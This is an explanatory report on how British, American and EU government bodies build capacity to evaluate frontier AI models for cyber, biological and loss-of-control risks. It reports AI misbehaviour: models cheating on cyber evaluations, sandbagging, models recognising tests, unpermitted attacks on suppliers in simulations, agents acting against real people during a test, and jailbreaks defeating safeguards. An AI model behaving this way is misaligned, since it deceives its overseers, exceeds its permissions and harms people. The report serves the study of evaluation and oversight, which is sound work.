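# How government AI evaluators build the capacity to assess extreme-risk models

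## What government AI evaluators do and what an extreme-risk assessment needs

Government AI evaluators are public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangers to national security and public safety. Their staff put questions to a model, hand it software tools and set it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network. They then tell officials, the model's developer and sometimes the public what it managed to do. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have such a body:

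- The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal power over AI companies. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has had its present name since February 2025.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, and works through voluntary agreements. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).
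- The AI Office sits inside the European Commission. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so in law its powers are the Commission's own. It has kept one name since the Commission set it up in January 2024.

The three bodies test models for different purposes. AISI is a research organisation that advises ministers and helps developers fix the problems its staff find. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government and also compares American systems with foreign ones. The AI Office is a regulator that can use evaluations to investigate breaches of the law.

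### The dangers in question

An extreme-risk model is an AI model that could cause or enable mass harm. It might do so through cyberattacks on targets such as a power grid, or by helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The other danger is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system.

Official descriptions of these risks vary. In *Our Research Agenda*, AISI chooses subjects by whether they could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. Of its six subjects, cyber misuse, dual-use science and autonomous systems match the dangers above, while the rest, such as criminal misuse and the manipulation of people, are broader. CAISI's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons",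 and it does not name loss of control. EU law uses the term "systemic risk", and the European Commission explains that a model can fall into that class because it is very capable or because it has a large effect on the EU's internal market.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Similarly, a driving test shows whether someone can park and brake, but not much about how they will drive afterwards. The cheapest capability evaluations are automated sets of questions and tasks. For hacking, evaluators also use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack safely. AISI supplements both with expert probing, in which teams of cyber and AI specialists work with a model until they find the limit of what it can do and how little human help it needs.

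Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a task on its first attempt may succeed with tools and another try. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods. Evaluators can write prompts that break a task into steps, give the model a command line or internet access, or generate many answers and keep the best. They can also build a scaffold, which is a program around the model that feeds the model's results back to it, or have several copies of the model criticise each other. These methods can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

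Uplift is the difference a model makes to how well a person does a task. If 30 of 50 home cooks succeed at an unfamiliar recipe when they can phone a chef, and 20 of another 50 succeed without one, the chef's uplift is 20 percentage points. An uplift study is a randomised trial that makes the same comparison between people with and without a model, using dangerous tasks or harmless stand-ins for them. The control group usually has internet access, because a model that only repeats what a search engine finds adds little danger, however well it scores on a quiz. The method is still unsettled. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems of running these trials. American officials have only a draft guide, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until February 2027.

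Safeguards are measures, such as refusals and monitoring, that stop a model from giving dangerous help. They don't change the model's underlying capabilities. To test refusals, AISI and other parts of the British government wrote a set of requests for help with crimes, such as hiding embezzlement from auditors, and reworded them many times. AISI tested a range of models on these requests and used another model to grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal.

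### Why a failed attempt proves little

If a model breaks into a test network, evaluators know it can do at least that, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and computing time it was given. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can therefore set a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper one.

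A model's measured score depends on the elicitation method and the computing budget, and it can't exceed the score the model would get with the best elicitation anyone could devise. Evaluators can try many set-ups and report the highest score they see, but they have no principled way to measure how far that score is from the maximum.

That gap can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common type of memory bug. When a different team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may need less help from a scaffold, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from a larger computing budget than older ones do. For one recent model, AISI's researchers estimated that the hacking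 tasks it completes four times out of five would take a human about 40 minutes when the model has a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and about four hours when it has 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a capped budget cuts off the longest ones first, and an attack on a real organisation is a long task.

One remedy is to raise the budget step by step and plot the score. If the score is still rising when the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If the score has levelled off, failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. On one medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. But a flat curve shows only that a larger budget would not help with the same setup. A new scaffold might still raise the score, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

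For misuse, evaluators do not strictly need C. They need to be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, because then their own failure is decent evidence that an attacker would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. Evaluators can get advantages that criminals lack, such as permission to train the model further on the dangerous task, or a version of it without safety training. The argument is weaker for hostile states, whose skill is secret, and it fails if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public or stolen. It also does not apply to loss of control, where the model itself takes the attacker's place and might use abilities that no tester found or underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

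Evaluators also need to check how a model passed a test before they count the success as proof of capability, because AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### From ability to risk

Capability scores alone cannot show how dangerous a model is once people can use it, because that depends partly on its safeguards. The useful measure of safeguards is how much effort it takes to get round them. A model's refusal of the first request is weak evidence that they are strong, because AISI's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, published an automated technique in February 2026 that defeats the defences of the best-protected systems.

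Extreme risk also depends on the model's tendencies, which matter most for loss of control. Evaluators can set up a honeypot, a situation in which the model could do harm apparently unobserved, and count how often it does. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked software suppliers without permission more often than the company's earlier models. Finding harmful behaviour is much more informative than finding none, because a capable model may recognise the test and behave accordingly. This is a practical concern, since in another AISI experiment an AI agent in a sealed test environment worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator. Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that nobody has even a theoretical method for measuring tendencies well enough to call a model safe. Measuring them can still reveal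 warning signs, but the absence of warning signs is weak support for releasing a model.

Evaluators then have to estimate the harm a model could cause. For cyberattacks, AISI's staff first work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and other security partners to identify scenarios that could do serious damage. They work out which abilities a model would need to make each scenario possible and how expert the human attacker would have to be, before relating test scores to the scenario. For loss of control, they use fault-tree analysis, a method from the nuclear and aviation industries in which analysts start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Government bodies have an advantage here because they can draw on national-security knowledge that companies and universities lack.

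### The six inputs

To assess extreme risks, an evaluator needs access to the model, specialist staff, tests, secure compute, money and a mandate. AISI advertises most of these to recruits: talented colleagues, substantial funding, computing resources and priority access to top models.

The reliability of an assessment depends partly on how much access the evaluator has to the model. An evaluator who can only send questions through the ordinary customer interface will often be testing the model's refusals instead of its underlying ability. Results are more reliable when the evaluator also has a version without refusals, permission to train the model further, information about how the developer built and protected it, and more time. Each of these is generally limited for outside evaluators.

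Evaluators need staff who can write the tests, both machine-learning engineers and people with first-hand knowledge of hacking or biology. AISI's early test suites took thousands of hours to build, and evaluators must add harder tasks as models improve.

Secure compute means computing facilities protected well enough to hold unreleased models or classified data. The facilities must prevent theft, since a model stripped of its refusals is worth stealing, and they must also contain the model. During a cyber evaluation by AISI in 2026, AI agents used the internet access that testers had given them to act against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It had the models, experts and tests it needed, but could not safely use them together until it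 had tightened internet controls and begun monitoring runs in real time. Most evaluation work was able to resume around the start of October.

Evaluators need money for staff and computing, and the lower-bound problem makes the computing expensive. AISI estimates that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. Every input also has a lead time, the interval between deciding to build a capacity and being able to use it, so evaluators must wait for a cleared biologist or a secure laboratory even after they have the budget.

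An evaluator's mandate determines what it may examine, whom it may tell, and whether anyone has to act on its findings. CAISI's mandate, for example, covers unclassified evaluations and also gives the same small body the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

An evaluator's scarcest input limits what it can assess. The AI Office has the strongest legal right of access of the three bodies, but *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the pool of independent experts it could call on as even smaller. AISI calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

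### Three kinds of access

AISI's access to models is voluntary and depends on the goodwill of the leading companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider this arrangement to be under threat. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI states that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. CAISI's agreements are voluntary too. ABC News contrasts voluntary testing with car safety, where a US agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards. Such testing gives companies expert criticism from people with government security knowledge, but a developer with something to hide can decline it.

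A government can also use its purchasing to gain access to models, since a company that wants to sell to it has a commercial reason to accept evaluation. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced a step in this direction, an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. CAISI is to help evaluate the models on USAi, a platform through which agencies try out and adopt AI. The agreement covers performance, security and usefulness in office work rather than weapons risk. Purchasing also gives a government no leverage over a developer that does not care about government sales.

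The EU can require access by law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, order corrective measures and obtain access to general-purpose models for evaluation, including their source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph notes that the Office may evaluate a model when the documents it has received are insufficient or when its scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. This power is therefore closer to an investigation than to a routine examination before release.

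When a developer publishes a model's weights, evaluators can test the model without permission, but attackers have it by then too. CAISI has assessed several open-weight Chinese models.

AISI warned in October 2026 that risks now emerge during development. Two years earlier, Barnett and Thiergart had argued that a badly misaligned model could escape its developer's control while it was still being trained or used only in-house. A test just before release, whether voluntary or required by law, would come too late to prevent such an escape.

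## Voluntary testing begins (2023 to mid-2025)

Until 2023, the companies that built the most advanced models did their own safety testing, sometimes with help from outside groups they invited. In May 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, asked the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let his government test their latest models before release. They agreed, and according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), no other country had yet reached such a deal. Sunak announced it in June as "early or priority access". His officials had negotiated that phrase with the companies but not the technical details, so nobody yet knew what the access would involve in practice.

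In July 2023, seven companies pledged in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* to test their models internally and externally before release, with independent experts doing part of the work. A company could keep that promise by hiring a private firm, without showing the model to any government. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the pledge covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It therefore excluded models already on sale and any new model that only matched them.

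Government testing became an international commitment at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a general declaration about AI's risks. A smaller group took part in the session on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, but not China, along with the EU and the main Western developers, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the three companies Sunak had met in May.

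The companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release for dangers to national security, safety and society. The UK government presented this as ending an arrangement in which companies alone judged whether their models were safe. TechMarketView's *AI Safety Summit concludes but was it a success* (2023) noted that the agreement was not legally binding, but found it more encouraging than the summit's general statements, which it considered underwhelming.

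### Two institutes, very unequal at the start

The British government announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023 with £100 million in funding, Computer Weekly reported, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November it became the AI Safety Institute. Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair, and Sunak promised to fund the institute for the rest of the decade.

The US AI Safety Institute opened inside NIST at about the same time, following President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. TIME reported that the British institute's £100 million ($127 million) was around ten times the American budget, which implies a US budget of about $13 million. TIME also described the US institute's offices in Maryland and Colorado as mouldy.

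Hogarth's first problem was a shortage of AI researchers. When he arrived in June 2023, the department that housed the taskforce employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May it had more than 30, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024).

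Salaries did not attract them. The taskforce's second progress report, which Computer Weekly covered, conceded that government could not compete with AI companies on pay and would have to compete on mission. Several other things helped:

- Well-known names came first and made the team credible to others. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, on its advisory board beside the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, recalled a candidate who had doubted that the team would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving, a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Irving joined a few months later.
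- People did not have to give up their careers. Yarin Gal became research director and kept a professorship at Oxford, while the two founders of a non-profit came on secondment.
- The taskforce bought or borrowed skills it lacked. It worked with ARC Evals, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and with the security firm Trail of Bits. It had 11 partner organisations by the second progress report and more than 20 by February 2024.
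- A civil servant from the prime minister's private office ran the organisation, and the prime minister's data science team supplied computing.

Hogarth measured progress by the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. Hogarth's *Frontier AI Taskforce* reported that the total rose from three in June 2023 to more than 50 after 11 weeks and 150 by November. By January it had reached only 168, so hiring had slowed. Combined experience is a rough guide to whether a team can run a test, but the speed is still striking for a body that had to follow ordinary civil service rules on spending and appointments.

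### Arguments about access

The first dispute was over model weights, which British officials wanted so they could study a model's inner workings and run it on government computers secure enough for classified questions. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. Officials dropped the request after concluding that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They privately admitted that asking had been a mistake, TIME reported, and decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them.

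Testing on a company's own servers created another problem, because its employees might watch. Some researchers feared that a company could then adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers agreed not to type classified information into the models, and used harmless stand-ins instead. Irving argued that a model that can give detailed laboratory advice about a safe virus can do so for a dangerous one. That is a reasonable inference about general skill, but tests with stand-ins can't show whether a model knows a particular secret.

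By spring 2024 it was unclear whether companies were giving any access before release. Politico, citing four unnamed people close to the matter, reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting the British institute test them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Others privately disputed the report, but nobody could settle it publicly because the companies' dealings over unreleased models were secret.

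Later disclosures indicate that some companies kept the Bletchley promise for at least some models, though outsiders could not tell how often they broke it. In May 2024 the British institute claimed to have tested one frontier model before deployment. Three people later told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before launch, and two of them said it had found no significant new risks. By November 2024 the institute had evaluated 16 models, and TIME could identify three that it had tested before launch: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

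A similar dispute arose over publication. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers used an open letter, the only sanction available to them, to accuse Google DeepMind of breaking this promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*).

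### The American agreements of August 2024

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. They also provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two institutes had agreed that April to make their testing compatible.

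This was more specific than Sunak's "early or priority access" because it covered each company's major new models both before and after release. But the memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST announced no minimum testing period and no requirement for a company to delay a release, fix a fault or explain why it had ignored advice. A developer could therefore give access a few days before launch and release the model without acting on the advice it received.

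The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified two further gaps in the agreements: they did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out some frontier companies. Officials did not sign more agreements until May 2026.

### The first joint tests

The two institutes ran their first joint test on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. Their second was on OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The institutes said their staff had access to each model for a limited period before release, but did not give the number of days. They shared their findings with each developer before launch, and published the Sonnet results four weeks after launch and the o1 results about two weeks after.

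Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet test also covered safeguards. Each institute ran its own tasks and compared the new model with others already on the market. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and they compared o1 with all four of these models.

In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe running the practical tasks through a simple scaffold that gave the model tools such as a command line and a Python interpreter. The model worked in a sealed environment until it succeeded or used up its allowance. Before running the full set, staff practised on a separate set of tasks, read the transcripts and fixed whatever was holding the model back.

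The hacking tasks were puzzles in which the model had to find a hidden string of text in a target system. The American institute used 40 public puzzles and allowed up to 100 messages per attempt. The British institute used 47, and kept 32 of them private so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Experts graded the British tasks by the skill they required. An "apprentice" is someone with one to three years of professional experience. A model passed a hacking task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

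| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking puzzles | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British hacking tasks, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| British hacking tasks, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US machine-learning tasks (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| British software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
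| British general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

These scores are now out of date, and most of the differences between them were too small to mean much even in 2024. The British apprentice level had only 13 or 14 tasks, so one extra success raised a score by about seven percentage points. TIME reported that the institutes had found Sonnet better than any other model they had tested at software engineering that might speed up AI research. But its lead over its predecessor on the American machine-learning tasks was not statistically significant. The clearest difference was in hacking, where o1 solved every American puzzle that any other model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography.

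Both reports include results for the same Sonnet model, so comparing them shows how much the tests themselves affect scores. Sonnet's score on British apprentice tasks rose from 36% in the first report to 46% in the second. On the American machine-learning tasks, it fell from 57% to at most 49% after the institute changed the number of attempts and the limits on each one. These differences of eight to ten points came from the tests and are as large as most of the gaps between models in the table.

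In biology, the American institute asked 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical research, covering DNA sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, figures and tables. Sonnet did worse than human experts on cloning, protocols and figures, matched them on tables, and slightly beat them on sequences when it had software tools. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1, it performed similarly overall to the other models. The American staff also turned 200 of the sequence questions into open-ended questions, and most models' scores fell, evidently because multiple choice had let them reach some answers by elimination.

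The questions covered ordinary laboratory work and fell far short of a weapons assessment. The American institute wrote that uplift studies in a real laboratory would better show what the models could enable. AISI kept its own biology findings private, which is defensible for sensitive material but left the public with only the weaker evidence on one of the gravest dangers.

AISI's staff also tested Sonnet by hand on some hacking tasks, giving it hints to see how much help it needed. In one task, which involved redirecting a network's users to a false address, the model found every device and formed a correct plan, progress that a score of zero would not have shown, but it could not carry out the plan even with an expert guiding it.

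The safeguards test, which had the clearest result, involved staff from both countries. American staff tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) on Sonnet, and most of them worked. British staff also used private jailbreaks and found that they could routinely get round the safeguards. The institutes noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other models, and that companies may have further protections outside the model. Anthropic mentioned the joint testing in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and released the model.

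### What the testers would not conclude

Both technical reports warn against taking the results as an indication of whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. The testers used one basic agent design and spent far less than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks, so they expected real users to get more out of the models. The early version of o1 they tested also made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its answers. Staff wrote workarounds, but AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability in the time it had.

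For extreme risks, the bigger limitation was that the tasks were too easy. AISI's scale for hacking skill ran up to well-resourced states, but most of its tasks were at the two lowest levels, and none tested the abilities of a state attacker. Neither institute tested social engineering or knowledge of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The tests could show that a model still had only an apprentice's skill, which was useful to know in 2024, but they would have been little help in judging a much more skilled one.

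Access was also limited. Irving told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out all risks, and that only the companies could run some of the necessary experiments. AISI could not have examined model weights even if a company had offered them, because it did not have the expertise or infrastructure at the time.

Despite these limits, the exercise gave both institutes practice they could not have got from public models alone. For o1, the American institute brought in hacking experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to read transcripts. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes. A small institute could borrow expertise from other agencies, which a private testing firm would find hard to do.

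### From safety to security

Both institutes soon lost their original political sponsors. Sunak lost the general election in the summer of 2024. The new Labour government had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, and in November the AI Safety Institute welcomed a plan to put it on a statutory footing. Neither the rules nor the plan had become law when the government renamed the institute in February 2025.

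Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the AI Security Institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected to dropping bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. Hogarth defended the change by saying that the institute had focused on security from the start.

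For extreme risks, the record mostly supports Hogarth. The institute's February 2024 plans already covered chemical and biological misuse, hacking, autonomous systems and safeguards. They also covered AI's direct effects on individuals and society, and Birtwistle's objection is stronger there. In March 2025, a month after the name change, the AI Security Institute published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control, so the new name did not confine its work to threats from human attackers.

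The American change went further. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. His administration kept the institute, but in June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick argued that national security had too often served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that the new centre would help American companies innovate. The centre continued voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and began work on foreign AI systems and foreign regulation.

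A practical argument for CAISI's new focus on "demonstrable" risks was that a small staff can do more with dangers it knows how to measure. The focus works well for hacking, since testers can see whether a model breaks into the test network, but poorly for loss of control, because a convincing demonstration might come only after people had lost the ability to correct the system.

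## Building tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks (2025 and 2026)

The joint tests of late 2024 were too easy to reveal much about extreme risks, and models soon became too capable for them. AISI spent the next two years building longer tasks that more closely resemble real attacks, laboratory problems or escapes from human control.

In December 2025 AISI published its first overview of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It draws on research into more than 30 systems and concentrates on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. A model normally attempted each task ten times, and AISI averaged the success rates. The institute wanted to show trends, not rank developers, so it left out the names of models and companies. It also withheld the details of dangerous tasks. Outsiders can therefore see the direction of progress but can't check a particular result.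 The figures below follow the best models AISI had tested at each date.

| Test | Early result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts (2022) | 60% above them |

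### Cyber: from puzzles to whole networks

AISI's cyber staff began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. They moved on to hacking puzzles and then to simulated attacks on whole networks. Each puzzle tests one skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The levels above apprentice on AISI's scale are practitioner, which means three to ten years of professional experience, and expert, which means at least ten.

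No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on such puzzles for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

Four skill levels make a coarse scale, so AISI also measures puzzles by how long they take human experts. Staff timed experts on more than a third of the puzzles and used experts' estimates for the rest. They then ran each model on the whole set and calculated its time horizon, the length of task at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

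In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it put the figure at 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. The February trend is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests models on its own software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. This is a useful check because an oddity in AISI's puzzles would not affect METR's results. AISI does not present the trend as a forecast, but officials use such trends when they set deadlines.

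Puzzles test skills in isolation, but a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that is good at every step can still lose track of the plan. Models struggled with this in 2025. One of AISI's cyber ranges contained nine flags, which are hidden strings of text that mark an attacker's progress. AISI tested models on the first three flags separately. The models were getting better at finding the easiest one but seldom found the other two.

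The Last Ones is a range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps lets evaluators compare models even when none of them finish.

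Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May, AISI had received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A pre-deployment result therefore applies to the version that evaluators tested, and a developer can improve a model considerably without changing its name.

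Both ranges were easier than most real targets because they had no defenders watching, little security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network.

For a harder test, AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing a range called Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended defensive practices, and its builders did not plant a way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, these two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had failed every time.

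Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. These results are much stronger evidence than the earlier successes because the models had to find weaknesses that nobody had planted, although the results all come from a single simulated network.

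Models are further from the maximum score on tests that use real products. Irregular, a security firm that has worked with AISI, runs a set of challenges called FrontierCyber on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates for the model of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite".

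### How far open-weight models trail

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model or add safeguards to every copy. Evaluators therefore want to know how soon open-weight models will match the hacking skills of the best closed models. AISI compares each open-weight model with the closed models that perform about as well, and counts the months between their releases.

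In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI used 70 of its 96 puzzles, so that it could compare the results with earlier scores, and allowed five attempts at each. On the puzzles, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the puzzles, and on the range it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

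AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them. The gap may also be slightly smaller than measured, because staff made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. Safeguards barely interfered. A full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model at list prices, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus.

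The British and American evaluators also jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete working attack. Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. As The Decoder noted, this fits the gap AISI had already measured, and Chinese models have been behind American ones on CAISI's own scale since early 2025.

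AISI had warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. In November, Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that the model did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new, better-protected ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The gap had broadly held, but anyone could now download a model far better at hacking than those available for download in the summer.

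### Biology and chemistry: from questions to the laboratory

AISI's biology and chemistry tests start with knowledge and progress to practical help. AISI keeps two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as laboratory techniques and experimental design. Specialists with PhDs or similar experience scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the specialists in biology in early 2024. By 2025 the best models scored 60% higher than the specialists, which works out to a score of about 61%.

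AISI's long-form tasks test whether a model can plan an experiment, which takes more than knowing the answers to questions. The model writes a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Other models mark it on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. To check the marking, AISI had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024.

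AISI also wrote questions about common laboratory problems, because a beginner may not know why an experiment went wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions, while the best models scored roughly 83%. Other questions include photographs, such as one of a contaminated petri dish, and models began to beat experts on these in mid-2025. Models remained weaker at some design work. They could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to assemble them in the right order.

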